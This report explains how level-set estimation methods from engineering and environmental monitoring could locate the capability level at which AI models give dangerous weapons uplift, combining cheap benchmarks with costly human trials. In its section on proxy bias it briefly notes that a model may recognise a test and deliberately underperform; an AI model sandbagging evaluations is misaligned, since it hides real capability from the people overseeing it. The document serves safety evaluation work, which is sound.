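# Locating a dangerous-capability threshold with cheap benchmarks and costly human trials

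## Capability thresholds, cheap tests and human trials

A dangerous-capability threshold is the level of harmful help from an AI model at which a developer or regulator calls for stronger safeguards. The largest AI companies publish these thresholds in safety frameworks and test new models against them before release. The harm usually involves a weapon or a cyberattack, and the help is whatever the model adds to what a person could already do with ordinary resources such as a search engine. Measuring that help directly requires an experiment on people, which is slow and expensive, so developers rely on cheap automated tests that don't measure it directly.

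Engineers and statisticians in other fields often need to find where a quantity crosses a limit, using one cheap, unreliable instrument and one accurate, costly one. Their methods are called multi-fidelity level-set estimation. Level-set estimation means finding the inputs at which an unknown function lies above a given value, using few measurements. Fidelity is how closely a source of measurements tracks the quantity of interest. Whether these methods carry over to dangerous capabilities depends a good deal on how inaccurate the cheap tests are and whether the size of that error is known.

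### How developers word their thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, includes a typical capability threshold. It covers AI systems able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A basic technical background means something like an undergraduate science degree. The policy does not quantify "significantly".

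Other developers word their thresholds differently. Amazon refers to "material uplift", where uplift is how much better people do with the model than without it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* refers to models that would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the published biological thresholds as slight variations on one core wording. The thresholds differ more in the comparison they imply. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, and Amazon uses other publicly available research and tools, which on one reading now includes rival chatbots.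 The same model could therefore meet one developer's threshold but not another's on identical evidence.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI's biological threshold is worded loosely enough that it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against risk-management practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Anthropic and Google have since issued new versions of their frameworks, but neither gives a number for chemical or biological uplift.

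Developers give numbers for some things other than uplift. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. For uplift, Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will be decisive, and Google expects "some level of subjective analysis". These statements probably reflect the state of the science, but they leave a problem, because a procedure for finding where a curve crosses a threshold requires someone to set the threshold first.

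Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, turned Amazon's "material uplift" into a decision rule for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Experts rate written plans without knowing which ones had AI help. Uplift counts as material when, on at least one rating, the gain is statistically significant and at least 10% of the rating's range. Both conditions must hold for people who use the model to write a plan from scratch and for people who use it to revise an earlier plan. In a study with 527 participants, a pre-release model met the rule in the radiological domain but not in the other three. A numerical threshold is therefore feasible, though this one applies to experts' opinions of written plans that nobody carried out. Gupta and colleagues expect the threshold values to need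 recalibration as models improve.

### Benchmarks and trials

A proxy benchmark is a cheap automated test, run without human users, whose score is used to estimate how much harmful help a model could give a person. Some are multiple-choice biology exams, and others give the model a long task in a simulated research environment.

A human-uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who have only ordinary resources such as the internet. In the better designs, researchers assign participants to the two groups at random, give both groups the same task and count how many people in each succeed. The word "uplift" causes some confusion because researchers on workplace productivity use it for any gain in performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison each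 time. This is good advice because a trial in which undergraduates do a safe laboratory task measures uplift only for undergraduates on that task.

Human trials cost far more than benchmarks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, estimates in its essay *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on another model costs a fraction of that. A trial big enough to give a clear answer costs millions. Trials also take months to plan, run and analyse (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*), and SecureBio thinks researchers might manage one a year, not one per model. They take a lot of labour too. In the Amazon study, organisers invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, and each plan then needed four to six expert ratings.

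Trials are noisy as well. A benchmark of 1,000 independent questions measures a score of 60% to within about three percentage points. None of the published uplift trials that Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate is nearly that precise. OpenAI split 100 participants into groups of 25 and found that people with the model did 1.15 times as well as those without it, a result that chance could easily produce. The research organisation RAND compared 15 teams and found a ratio of 0.94. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported a ratio of 2.1 for drafting weapons-acquisition plans, and its next system card gave 1.5 for the same model on a task with the same description. The set-up may have changed between the two reports, or the difference may be due to chance.

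A benchmark's main error is proxy bias rather than noise. Proxy bias is the difference between the benchmark's result and what the trial would find for the same model. Adding questions does not reduce it, and its direction is hard to predict. The score is too high if test answers leaked into the model's training data. It is too low if the testers prompted the model poorly or gave it fewer tools than a determined user would, or if the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. A benchmark also has no human participants, so it misses factors such as whether a novice knows what to ask or can follow the answer in the lab.

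A common response to this problem is to use benchmarks only to rule out danger. OpenAI describes its scalable evaluations as proxies, some of which can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, though a high score does not establish that it has. SecureBio defends benchmarks on similar grounds, but adds that wrongly clearing a model is far worse than raising a false alarm. The logic is sound if the benchmark never understates the danger. But OpenAI also treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later achieve, so a low score rules out rather little. OpenAI adds safety margins to compensate, which is sensible, but the right margin depends on how much the benchmark understates the danger, which is unknown.

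### Uplift as a ratio

Suppose 50 people attempt a task with only the internet and 10 succeed. Another 50 attempt it with a model and 15 succeed. The success rates are 20% and 30%, so the risk ratio, the second rate divided by the first, is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean the model made no difference. The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the event that researchers count is usually an illness.

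Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, here 0.41. On this scale, zero means no effect, and a doubling and a halving are equally far from zero, at 0.69 and −0.69. Random error in the logarithm also follows a bell curve more closely than error in the ratio does, which matters for methods that assume a bell curve.

In the example trial, which has 100 participants, the group with the model has 50% more successes than the group without it. The standard 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.75 to 3.0, so the data are consistent with the model slightly hindering people or tripling their success. With four times as many participants and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 1.06 and 2.1. That result would show that the model helps, but could not distinguish a small effect from a doubling.

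The problem is worse for hard tasks, which are the ones of most concern. If 1 person in 50 succeeds without the model and 5 in 50 succeed with it, the ratio is 5 and the interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 41. If nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues, who define uplift as a ratio and do not take its logarithm, treat an infinite value as a sign of a wholly new capability. That is reasonable if the true baseline is zero, but in a small trial there may be no successes only because the group was small.

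The choice of scale also changes which models look dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. A model that raises the chance of success from 10% to 20% has a ratio of only 2, but its gain of ten percentage points would satisfy the size condition in Gupta and colleagues' rule. A model that raises the chance from 1% to 5% reaches the ratio of 5, but its gain of four points would not satisfy that condition. Both scales are valid. The ratio is the factor by which the model multiplies the number of successes, while the difference is how many more people succeed out of every hundred who try. The difference is easier to estimate when the baseline is close to zero.

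### The problem stated formally

Let x be a model's position on a capability scale, which gives each model a single number, usually based on many benchmark scores. Let g(x) be the log uplift we would measure in a very large trial of a model at x. Let h be the threshold for log uplift, so a developer who decides to act when a model doubles people's success sets h at ln 2, or about 0.69. The task is to find the superlevel set, which is all values of x for which g(x) is greater than h. If uplift always rises with capability, this set is every x above a single crossing point, where g(x) equals h.

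Nobody can observe g(x) directly. A trial gives g(x) plus random noise, at great expense. The benchmark gives a cheap reading

p(x) = g(x) + bias(x)

where bias(x) may be positive or negative and may change from one model to the next. (A raw score of 63% is not a log uplift, so somebody must first convert it, and any error in the conversion ends up in the bias.) Say the benchmark reading for a new model is 0.80, comfortably above 0.69. With a bias of 0.30, the true log uplift is 0.50 and the model is below the threshold. With a bias of −0.30, it is 1.10, which means a tripling. Without some outside knowledge of the bias, the cheap reading does not settle which side of the line the model is on.

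An *acquisition rule* chooses which input to measure next and, where there are several sources, which source to use. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) describes how the rule is used in engineering, where it picks the input and the fidelity of the source together. A cheap source is worth using if it reduces uncertainty about the expensive quantity, or about something derived from it, such as the boundary at which a structure fails. An engineer can usually run the simulation at any input, but an AI developer can test only the models that exist, which are scattered unevenly along x.

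Most of the difficulty comes from the proxy's bias. *Beyond Static Bias* (2026) presents a multi-fidelity method for a proxy that improves over time, which seems close to what AI evaluation needs. However, the method assumes a known bound on the average mismatch between proxy and target, and the paper leaves estimating that bound from data to future work.

### A Gaussian process in words

The usual way to represent an unknown curve such as g(x) is a Gaussian process, a probability model over functions that gives an estimate and a standard deviation at every input. Suppose a surveyor on a foggy hillside wants to know where a path climbs above 500 metres, but has exact heights at only three spots. Many reasonably smooth curves pass through those three heights. The curves meet at the measured spots, spread apart between them, and spread further beyond the last one. At each point along the path,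 the middle of the curves is the estimate and their spread is the uncertainty. The surveyor can stop looking where all the curves lie below 500 metres, but another measurement is useful where some lie above that height and others below it.

A hiker's wristwatch altimeter also gives a height every few steps, but it is off by an amount that shifts with the weather. Its readings show the shape of the climb, and the exact heights show how far to move that shape up or down. If the error is constant along the path, one exact height corrects the entire profile, but if it drifts, the surveyor needs several, plus some idea of how fast it can drift. A Gaussian process can treat the drift as a second unknown curve with its own bundle of possible curves. How sharply either curve may bend is an assumption that the user supplies or estimates from the data, and three exact heights barely constrain it.

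If capability jumps suddenly in a range that no human trial has measured, the bundle of plausible curves would be far too narrow. SecureBio raises a similar possibility for biology, where benchmark scores tend to rise predictably but real-world usefulness may jump once a model is good enough, as happened with coding agents.

### The nearest existing work

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies this whole procedure to dangerous capabilities, but research on replacing trials with cheap tests is moving quickly and a similar study may exist. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) examines when offline evaluations can replace trials of language-model systems in general. *ProEval* (2026) uses a Gaussian process to find a superlevel set, but the set consists of test inputs on which one model fails, not of models that exceed a danger threshold.

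Vaccaro and colleagues make the closest proposal, a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, with human trials kept for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a preset threshold. SecureBio similarly hopes to find "correlates of uplift", like the blood markers that predict whether a vaccine will protect someone. Vaccaro and colleagues do not fit their regression, evidently because there is too little data. Their table of published studies contains nine uplift ratios, from different tasks and teams, and a formula with even four or five benchmarks would use up most of that information. For now the evidence has to come from problems outside AI where the method demonstrably works, and from AI trials that researchers ran for other reasons but that test one or another of its assumptions.

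## Mapping algae in Lake Zürich: how level-set estimation works

Algal blooms can harm other life in a lake, so biologists track chlorophyll, the pigment that algae produce, and look for areas where it exceeds a threshold chosen by experts. On Lake Zürich, a robot boat can take a reading with a probe at any position and depth, but each reading uses time and battery power. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) presents an algorithm that picks the next place to measure and marks each part of the lake as above or below the threshold once the evidence is strong enough.

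The algorithm, called LSE, assumes a single instrument. Choosing among several instruments with different costs requires additional methods that build on the same formulas.

### Estimates and uncertainty from a few readings

Let f(x) be the true chlorophyll level at location x. It corresponds to g(x), the log uplift of a model at position x on the capability scale. After t readings, a Gaussian process gives a mean μₜ(x) and a variance σₜ²(x) at every location, measured or not:

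μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

The kernel k(x, x′) describes how strongly the values at two locations vary together before any readings, and k(x, x) is the variance at x before any readings. The column kₜ(x) lists the kernel values between x and each of the t measured locations, and the table Kₜ lists them for every pair of measured locations. The column yₜ holds the readings. σ² without a subscript is the noise variance of a single reading, and I is the identity matrix, so σ²I adds the noise variance to each diagonal entry of Kₜ. The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse. The formulas assume that f averages zero before any readings, so users normally subtract a typical level first.

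The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. Readings at locations closely related to x get more weight, and the inverse matrix reduces the weight of readings that largely duplicate one another. Each reading reduces the variance from its original value.

Suppose a single reading is 2.0, the original variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. At the measured location, the mean is 2.0/1.25 = 1.6 and the variance is 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2, which gives a standard deviation of 0.45. The mean is lower than the reading because part of the reading is treated as noise. At a second location whose kernel value with the first is 0.5, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.89. Where the kernel value is zero, the reading changes neither the mean nor the standard deviation.

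Most of the assumptions are in the kernel, including its length scale, which is roughly the distance over which values stay closely related. Hitz, Gotovos and colleagues later ran a version of the algorithm on the boat itself. In *Fully Autonomous Focused Exploration for Robotic Environmental Monitoring* (2014), they used a length scale of about 148 metres horizontally and 1.6 metres vertically. A reading at a depth of ten metres therefore helps to estimate the level at the same depth a hundred metres away, but has almost no effect on the estimate five metres above it.

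The variance formula doesn't include the readings yₜ, so for a given kernel the uncertainty depends only on where the boat has measured. A very surprising reading doesn't widen the uncertainty, so someone has to notice it and refit the kernel.

### The algorithm step by step

LSE works through a finite list of candidate locations, all of them unclassified at the start. In each round it computes a confidence interval for every location still unclassified:

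Qₜ(x) = [μₜ₋₁(x) − √βₜ σₜ₋₁(x), μₜ₋₁(x) + √βₜ σₜ₋₁(x)]

Here √βₜ is the number of standard deviations on each side of the mean. The algorithm then keeps only the overlap between the new interval and all earlier ones for that location, Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ Qₜ(x). If the first interval runs from 0.5 to 2.0 and the second from 0.8 to 2.3, the location keeps 0.8 to 2.0, so the bounds can only tighten. This makes the algorithm easier to analyse, and it is harmless as long as every interval contains the true value, but if one interval misses it, later readings can't correct the error.

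The algorithm then classifies locations using a tolerance ε, in the same units as the readings. It puts a location in the superlevel set if the bottom of its interval plus ε is greater than h, and in the set below the threshold if the top of its interval minus ε is no greater than h. Otherwise, the location stays unclassified. A classified location keeps its label until the end.

To choose the next measurement, LSE computes the *ambiguity* of each unclassified location:

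aₜ(x) = min{max Cₜ(x) − h, h − min Cₜ(x)}

The threshold splits the interval into two pieces, and the ambiguity is the length of the shorter one. In each round, the boat measures where the ambiguity is largest, and the new reading updates the Gaussian process. The algorithm classifies a location once its ambiguity falls below ε, and stops when it has classified every location.

### The straddle rule and a worked example

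Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, had already proposed a very similar way to choose measurements. They wanted to know which combinations of seven cosmological parameters fit the observed cosmic background radiation, and testing each combination took a three-minute simulation. Their *straddle* rule picks the point with the highest value of 1.96σ − |μ − h|.

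Ambiguity reduces to this formula if the algorithm uses only the latest interval instead of intersecting it with earlier ones. With b = √βₜ, the interval extends μ + bσ − h above the threshold and h − μ + bσ below it. Ambiguity is the shorter of these two lengths, bσ − |μ − h|. Setting b to 1.96, the usual value for a 95% interval, gives straddle.

Consider three locations with a threshold of h = 1.5, no tolerance and b = 1.96.

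| Location | Mean | Standard deviation | Interval | Ambiguity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.81 to 2.99 | none | Above |
| B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.22 to 2.18 | 0.68 | Measure next |
| C | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.21 to 1.99 | 0.29 | Wait |

The whole interval for A lies above 1.5, so A is settled. The boat goes to B, although the estimate for C is closer to the threshold and the current map is more likely to be wrong about C. There is a 31% chance that C is really below the threshold and a 27% chance that B is really above it. A rule that always measured the location the map was most likely to have wrong would choose C.

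Bryan and colleagues also tested that rule. On a two-dimensional test function, it had not reached 99% accuracy after 10,000 measurements, because once it found a point near the boundary, it kept measuring close by. Straddle needed 106 measurements on average, compared with 207 for measuring wherever the variance was highest and 617 for random choice. On a four-dimensional function with a 95% target, straddle needed 1,265 measurements, highest variance 2,320 and random choice 6,254.

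Now suppose the boat measures B, reads 0.9, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The estimate for B becomes 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.19. Its interval runs from 0.58 to 1.31, so B is classified as below the threshold of 1.5 after one reading. If C's estimate stays at 1.6, the boat needs 15 more readings there before C's whole interval is above 1.5. If the estimate were only half as far from the threshold, it would need about four times as many. With a tolerance of 0.3, LSE would classify C as above without another reading, because the lower end of its interval is 1.21, and 1.21 + 0.3 is already above 1.5. However, C's true value might be 1.3, which is below the threshold.

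### The guarantee and its conditions

Gotovos and colleagues proved that LSE stops after a limited number of measurements and that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any location it puts on the wrong side of the threshold has a true value within ε of the threshold. The user chooses both ε and δ. For one common smooth kernel, the limit on the number of measurements grows a little faster than 1/ε², so halving ε raises that limit at least fourfold.

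The proof requires wide intervals. The theorem sets βₜ = 2 log(|D|π²t²/(6δ)), where |D| is the number of candidate locations. With 10,000 locations and δ = 0.05, the intervals must extend 5.0 standard deviations on each side in the first round and 6.6 by the hundredth. Gotovos and colleagues found this too conservative and used 3 standard deviations in their experiments, so the guarantee doesn't cover their reported results. This is common practice, and Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues (2016), in *Truncated Variance Reduction*, also used narrower intervals in their experiments than their theorem requires.

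The most demanding condition is that f must come from a *known* Gaussian process. The user has to know the kernel, including its length scales, and the noise variance before taking the first reading. Without some such assumption, a few samples give no information about the places in between. But if the assumed length scale is too long, the confidence intervals between measurements are too narrow, so LSE will misclassify places where the boat has never been.

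In practice, people estimate the kernel from separate data. For the lake, Gotovos and colleagues fitted it to a second set of chlorophyll measurements from Lake Zürich. For another test, on internet delays to 1,768 servers around the world, they set aside 200 measurements to fit it. Bogunovic and colleagues, who likewise assume a known kernel in their theory, leave the effect of using a wrong kernel to future work. Human-uplift trials have no comparable data for fitting a kernel, since Vaccaro and colleagues' table of published results has nine ratios from different tasks.

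Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) offer partial protection. Their rule is designed to enlarge the region that the Gaussian process identifies as above the threshold, and it includes a variance term so that the search keeps exploring. They prove that a guarantee on this exploration holds even when the assumed Gaussian process is wrong. However, the guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it applies as the number of measurements grows without limit, so it gives little assurance to someone who can afford only three.

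LSE also assumes that f stays the same during the measurements and that any location on the list can be measured. Both assumptions are reasonable for a lake over an afternoon.

### How well it worked on the lake

The 2013 lake test was a simulation based on real data. The boat had taken 2,024 chlorophyll measurements in a vertical slice of the lake. Gotovos and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to them, used it to estimate values on a 100-by-100 grid, and treated those estimates as the true values. They set the threshold at 1.3 relative fluorescence units (RFU), a measure of how strongly the water glows under the probe's light. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of locations marked "above" that really are above the threshold) and recall (the share of locations above the threshold that the method finds).

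LSE and straddle performed about equally well, as their similar formulas would suggest, and both clearly beat measuring wherever the variance was highest. The server data gave the same ranking. Bogunovic and colleagues repeated the lake test with a threshold of 1.5 on a coarser grid, averaging over 100 starting points, and again found that LSE and straddle performed about equally well and beat the variance rule. However, the simulated lake came from a Gaussian process, so the method's main assumption was close to true by construction.

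Two variations on the test matter for costly trials. In the first, the boat chose 30 locations at a time instead of one. The variance formula doesn't use the readings, so the algorithm can calculate how much each planned measurement will reduce uncertainty before the boat takes it. Accuracy fell only slightly, while choosing one location at a time meant travelling more than six times as far to reach an F1 of 0.95. An organisation whose trials each take months could likewise plan several together and lose only a little accuracy.

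In the second variation, the algorithm was not given the threshold and had to find the area above 74% of the lake's unknown maximum. Gotovos and colleagues chose 74% because it worked out to the same 1.3 RFU, so the correct map was identical. Reaching high accuracy still took notably more measurements, and a version of straddle adapted to this task got stuck on a wrong estimate of the maximum. Leaving the threshold vague therefore requires more measurements, even when the vague and exact definitions pick out the same area.

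Hitz and colleagues then tested the approach in the lake. On three days in August 2013, a boat travelled back and forth along a 500-metre line to find where the pigment of a toxic cyanobacterium exceeded 8 RFU. Their version plans a path several steps ahead, since a boat can't jump between distant points. Before and after each adaptive run, the boat also covered the area on a uniform grid. Uniform coverage did better in the early passes, but by the end, the adaptive runs had reduced the uncertainty near the threshold to 73%, 68% and 71% of what remained after uniform coverage. This gain is useful but smaller than in the simulations. Uncertainty here means the Gaussian process's own variance, because the true boundary in the lake is unknown.

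The uniform runs also served to check whether the algae had moved. Maps from before and after each adaptive run agreed closely, with F1 scores between 0.955 and 0.976. If the bloom had drifted, the early readings would have reflected a boundary that no longer existed, and the formulas would not have shown the change.

### Looking one step ahead

LSE and straddle score a location by the uncertainty at that location alone, but a reading also reduces the uncertainty nearby. *Sequential design of computer experiments* (Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2010) develops rules that take this into account. The rules are for engineers who want to estimate the probability that a system fails, meaning that f exceeds a limit, when each value of f requires a long computer simulation. The paper calls the region of failure the *excursion set*. Random sampling is impractical for rare failures. Estimating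 a failure probability of 0.2% to within a tenth of its value this way takes about 50,000 simulations, or 35 days at a minute each.

At each input x, the Gaussian process gives a probability p(x) that x is in the excursion set. The chance of misclassifying x is the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x), which is how the example above arrives at 27% and 31%. To score a candidate measurement, the procedure considers a range of results it might produce. For each result, it updates the Gaussian process and adds up the chance of misclassification over all inputs, giving more weight to inputs the system is more likely to encounter. It then averages these totals over the possible results and next measures the candidate with the lowest average.

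Bect and colleagues call this approach *stepwise uncertainty reduction*. It chooses each measurement as if it were the last, because computing the best full sequence is infeasible beyond a few steps. Even the one-step version is slow, and *Fast parallel kriging-based stepwise uncertainty reduction* introduced criteria that select several points at once.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

A chlorophyll probe gives a reading on a continuous scale, whereas a participant in an uplift trial usually either completes the task or fails. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to pass-or-fail outcomes in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*. They work on perception, where a typical question is how strong a signal must be before people detect it 75% of the time. The Gaussian process models a hidden quantity f(x), and the cumulative normal distribution converts f(x)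 into a probability of success.

A single yes-or-no answer carries very little information. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.43 when the success rate p is 0.75. In the perception experiments, people who can't detect the signal guess correctly half the time, so the success rate ranges only from 0.5 to 1, and the noise in one answer is nearly as large as that range. Measuring the success rate at a single setting with a standard deviation of 0.05 takes about 75 answers. Uplift is even harder to measure because it compares two success rates, each with its own noise.

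With this much noise, some of the rules that worked on the lake stopped working. On a two-dimensional problem, every level-set rule that Letham and colleagues tried beat a quasi-random baseline, which spreads measurements evenly. On an eight-dimensional problem, straddle did worse than the baseline. It kept measuring at the edges of the space, where a Gaussian process is always most uncertain, because single answers never reduced that uncertainty enough for it to move elsewhere. Rules that chose measurements by their expected effect on the whole map did best. A simulation built from one person's answers in a real vision experiment gave similar results, with straddle no better than the baseline. Letham and colleagues recommend always including such a baseline, which much of the earlier literature had not done. An AI capability scale has one dimension, so the edge problem should be milder there,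 but the noise in each answer is just as large.

### When to stop

LSE stops when it has classified every location. With no tolerance, this may never happen, because a location whose true value is almost exactly h can remain unclassified however many readings LSE takes there. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) found that waiting to classify every point often used up the entire budget when measurements were noisy.

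Their solution adds a third label for points too close to call, meaning that the true value is within ε/2 of the threshold. For each point the Gaussian process gives three probabilities: that the point is above the threshold, that it is below, and that it is outside the close band. The procedure takes the smallest of the three, adds these up over all points and stops when the total is 1% or less. At that moment the three-way classification is ε-accurate with a probability of at least 99%. (The paper writes δ for this 99%, whereas Gotovos and colleagues use δ for the chance of failure.)

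Location C shows the effect. Suppose the close band runs from 1.2 to 1.8. With a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, C contributes 0.18 to the total, which is the probability that its value is outside the band. If further readings halve the standard deviation, the contribution falls to 0.02, although there is still a 16% chance that C is below the threshold. The procedure labels C too close to call and takes its remaining measurements elsewhere. In a safety decision, this label would be accurate, but somebody would still have to decide what to do with a model that receives it.

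Ishibashi and colleagues tested the rule on data from two silicon ingots, looking for regions too contaminated for solar cells. The rule stopped once accuracy had levelled off, while the one that waits for every point to be classified never stopped. A competing rule based on estimated F1 scores stopped sooner, when accuracy was still slowly rising. The 99% is only as reliable as the Gaussian process used to calculate all three probabilities.

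The same experiments cast some doubt on the value of sophisticated acquisition rules. On three noisy test functions, no rule did much better than measuring wherever the variance was highest, the baseline that straddle had easily beaten in 2005. Noise may explain part of the difference, and so may the kernel, which Ishibashi and colleagues re-estimated after each measurement instead of fixing in advance. One rule never revised a classification, so it could not correct early mistakes and ended with lower accuracy on the ingots than the others. The original LSE has the same weakness, so a developer who used it would want a way to re-examine a model already classed as below the threshold.

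### One axis and one crossing point

Most of this machinery exists because a boundary in a lake can wind about or break into separate pieces. If g(x) rises steadily along a single capability scale, there is only one crossing to find, and Bryan and colleagues note that standard root-finding methods such as bisection apply in one dimension. Bisection measures the middle of the range, discards the half that can't contain the crossing, and repeats. On a scale from 0 to 100 with the crossing at 62, the first three measurements are at 50, 75 and 62.5. Seven exact measurements locate the crossing to within one point, while checking every whole number in turn could take about a hundred. Bisection saves so many measurements that Lipor (2017), mapping where a lake is short of oxygen, split the search for a two-dimensional boundary into several one-dimensional searches and combined the results.

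The Gaussian process formulas above do not include the assumption that g always rises. A user who believes this has to add it, and will then be unable to discover a second crossing.

Bisection also requires every measurement to be correct. If each has a 10% chance of indicating the wrong side of the threshold, the chance that seven in a row are all correct is 48%, and a single error discards the half that contains the crossing. Errors become more likely as the search narrows, because later measurements are nearer the threshold. If the true success rates are 20% and 30%, as in the earlier example with 50 people per group, about one trial in four would show at least a doubling, although the true ratio is only 1.5. *A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation* (Kearns, Jedynak and Lipor) gives one of the existing methods for noisy one-dimensional searches, designed for a fixed number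 of measurements.

A developer can run trials only on models that exist, which makes the search a little shorter. Among 30 models ranked by capability, five error-free trials would be enough to find where uplift crosses the threshold. SecureBio considers one trial a year feasible, and at that rate the search would take five years.

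## Finding a chemical reactor's stability limit with a cheap, biased model

A tubular reactor is a pipe in which chemicals react as they flow through. When the reaction gives off heat, the mixture warms, which speeds up the reaction and warms the mixture further. Depending on the operating conditions, a disturbance either dies away or the temperature keeps swinging up and down. Engineers can use two simulations to find the boundary between these behaviours. The accurate one takes 500 to 3,000 times as much computation as the other, whose results differ from the accurate ones by an unknown amount.

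Marques, Lam and Willcox (2018), in *Contour location via entropy reduction leveraging multiple information sources*, used this problem to test the CLoVER (Contour Location Via Entropy Reduction) method. They varied only the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of the reaction with the speed of the flow. The problem therefore has the same form as the search for a dangerous-capability threshold, with one axis, one crossing point, a cheap, biased source and an expensive, unbiased one.

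CLoVER looks for the inputs at which a function g equals zero. (For any other threshold h, the user first subtracts h from g.) Marques and colleagues built g from the temperature at the end of the reactor. Where oscillations die away, g is their growth rate, which is negative. Where they persist, g is positive and equals a constant times their squared amplitude. Squaring helps because the amplitude rises steeply just past this kind of transition, roughly like a square root, so its square rises almost in a straight line. A Gaussian process can fit that easily. It fits a jump less well, and *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) notes that level-set methods of this type need a function that is at least continuous.

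### One process for the truth and one for the bias

Let source 0 be the expensive simulation, which gives g itself, and number the cheap sources 1, 2 and so on. CLoVER assumes that

gᵢ(x) = g(x) + δᵢ(x)

where gᵢ(x) is the value from cheap source i and δᵢ(x) is its bias. This is the earlier equation for a benchmark reading, p(x) = g(x) + bias(x). What CLoVER adds is a Gaussian process for g and a separate, independent one for each bias. Readings from two different sources are then related only through g. Two readings from the same cheap source also share a bias, so the kernel for that source is the kernel of g plus the kernel of δᵢ. With these kernels in place, the formulas from the lake give an estimate of g and a standard deviation at every input, using all the readings at once.

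An expensive run at one input can improve a cheap reading at another, as a small example shows. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and that, before any runs, g has mean 0 and variance 1 and the bias has mean 0 and variance 0.25. At input A, the engineer runs both simulations and gets 1.4 from the expensive one and 2.0 from the cheap one, so the bias at A is 0.6. At input B, the engineer runs only the cheap simulation and gets 1.7. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that g at A carries no information about g at B, so only the bias links the two inputs.

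| Runs the engineer uses | Expected bias at B | Estimate of g at B | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap run at B only | 0 | 1.36 | 0.45 | 0.48 to 2.24 | Undecided |
| Both runs at A as well, bias correlation 0.9 | 0.54 | 1.11 | 0.21 | 0.69 to 1.52 | Above |
| Both runs at A as well, bias correlation 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.18 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.96 | Undecided |

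The three runs are enough to classify B without an expensive run there if the biases at A and B have a correlation of 0.9, but not if the correlation is 0.5. The correlation depends on the length scale of the bias kernel, which the engineer has to assume or estimate.

CLoVER therefore starts by running every source at the same inputs and subtracting their outputs to observe each bias directly. Marques and colleagues recommend repeating this throughout the search. Whenever the algorithm chooses the expensive source, the user also runs all the cheap ones at that input and re-estimates the kernels. This pairing would be easy to arrange in AI evaluation, since running a benchmark on a model that has already been through a human trial costs little, but getting enough trials is difficult.

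### The older Kennedy–O'Hagan model

Most work with several simulators goes back to Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, whose example was a pair of oil-reservoir simulators. Their model builds the expensive output from the cheap one:

high(x) = ρ·low(x) + δ(x)

The number ρ rescales the biased model's output, and δ(x) is a Gaussian process that models the remaining difference. *Bayesian learning of orthogonal embeddings for multi-fidelity Gaussian Processes* (2020) gives ρ as the covariance of the two models' outputs divided by the variance of the biased model's output, which is the slope of an ordinary regression line.

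With ρ equal to 1, this looks like CLoVER's equation rearranged, but Kennedy and O'Hagan assume that δ is independent of the cheap output, whereas CLoVER assumes that the bias is independent of the truth. In the example above, a single cheap reading of 2.0 would give an estimate of 1.6 under CLoVER, because part of any high reading is probably bias. Kennedy and O'Hagan's model, with ρ = 1 and an average δ of zero, would give 2.0.

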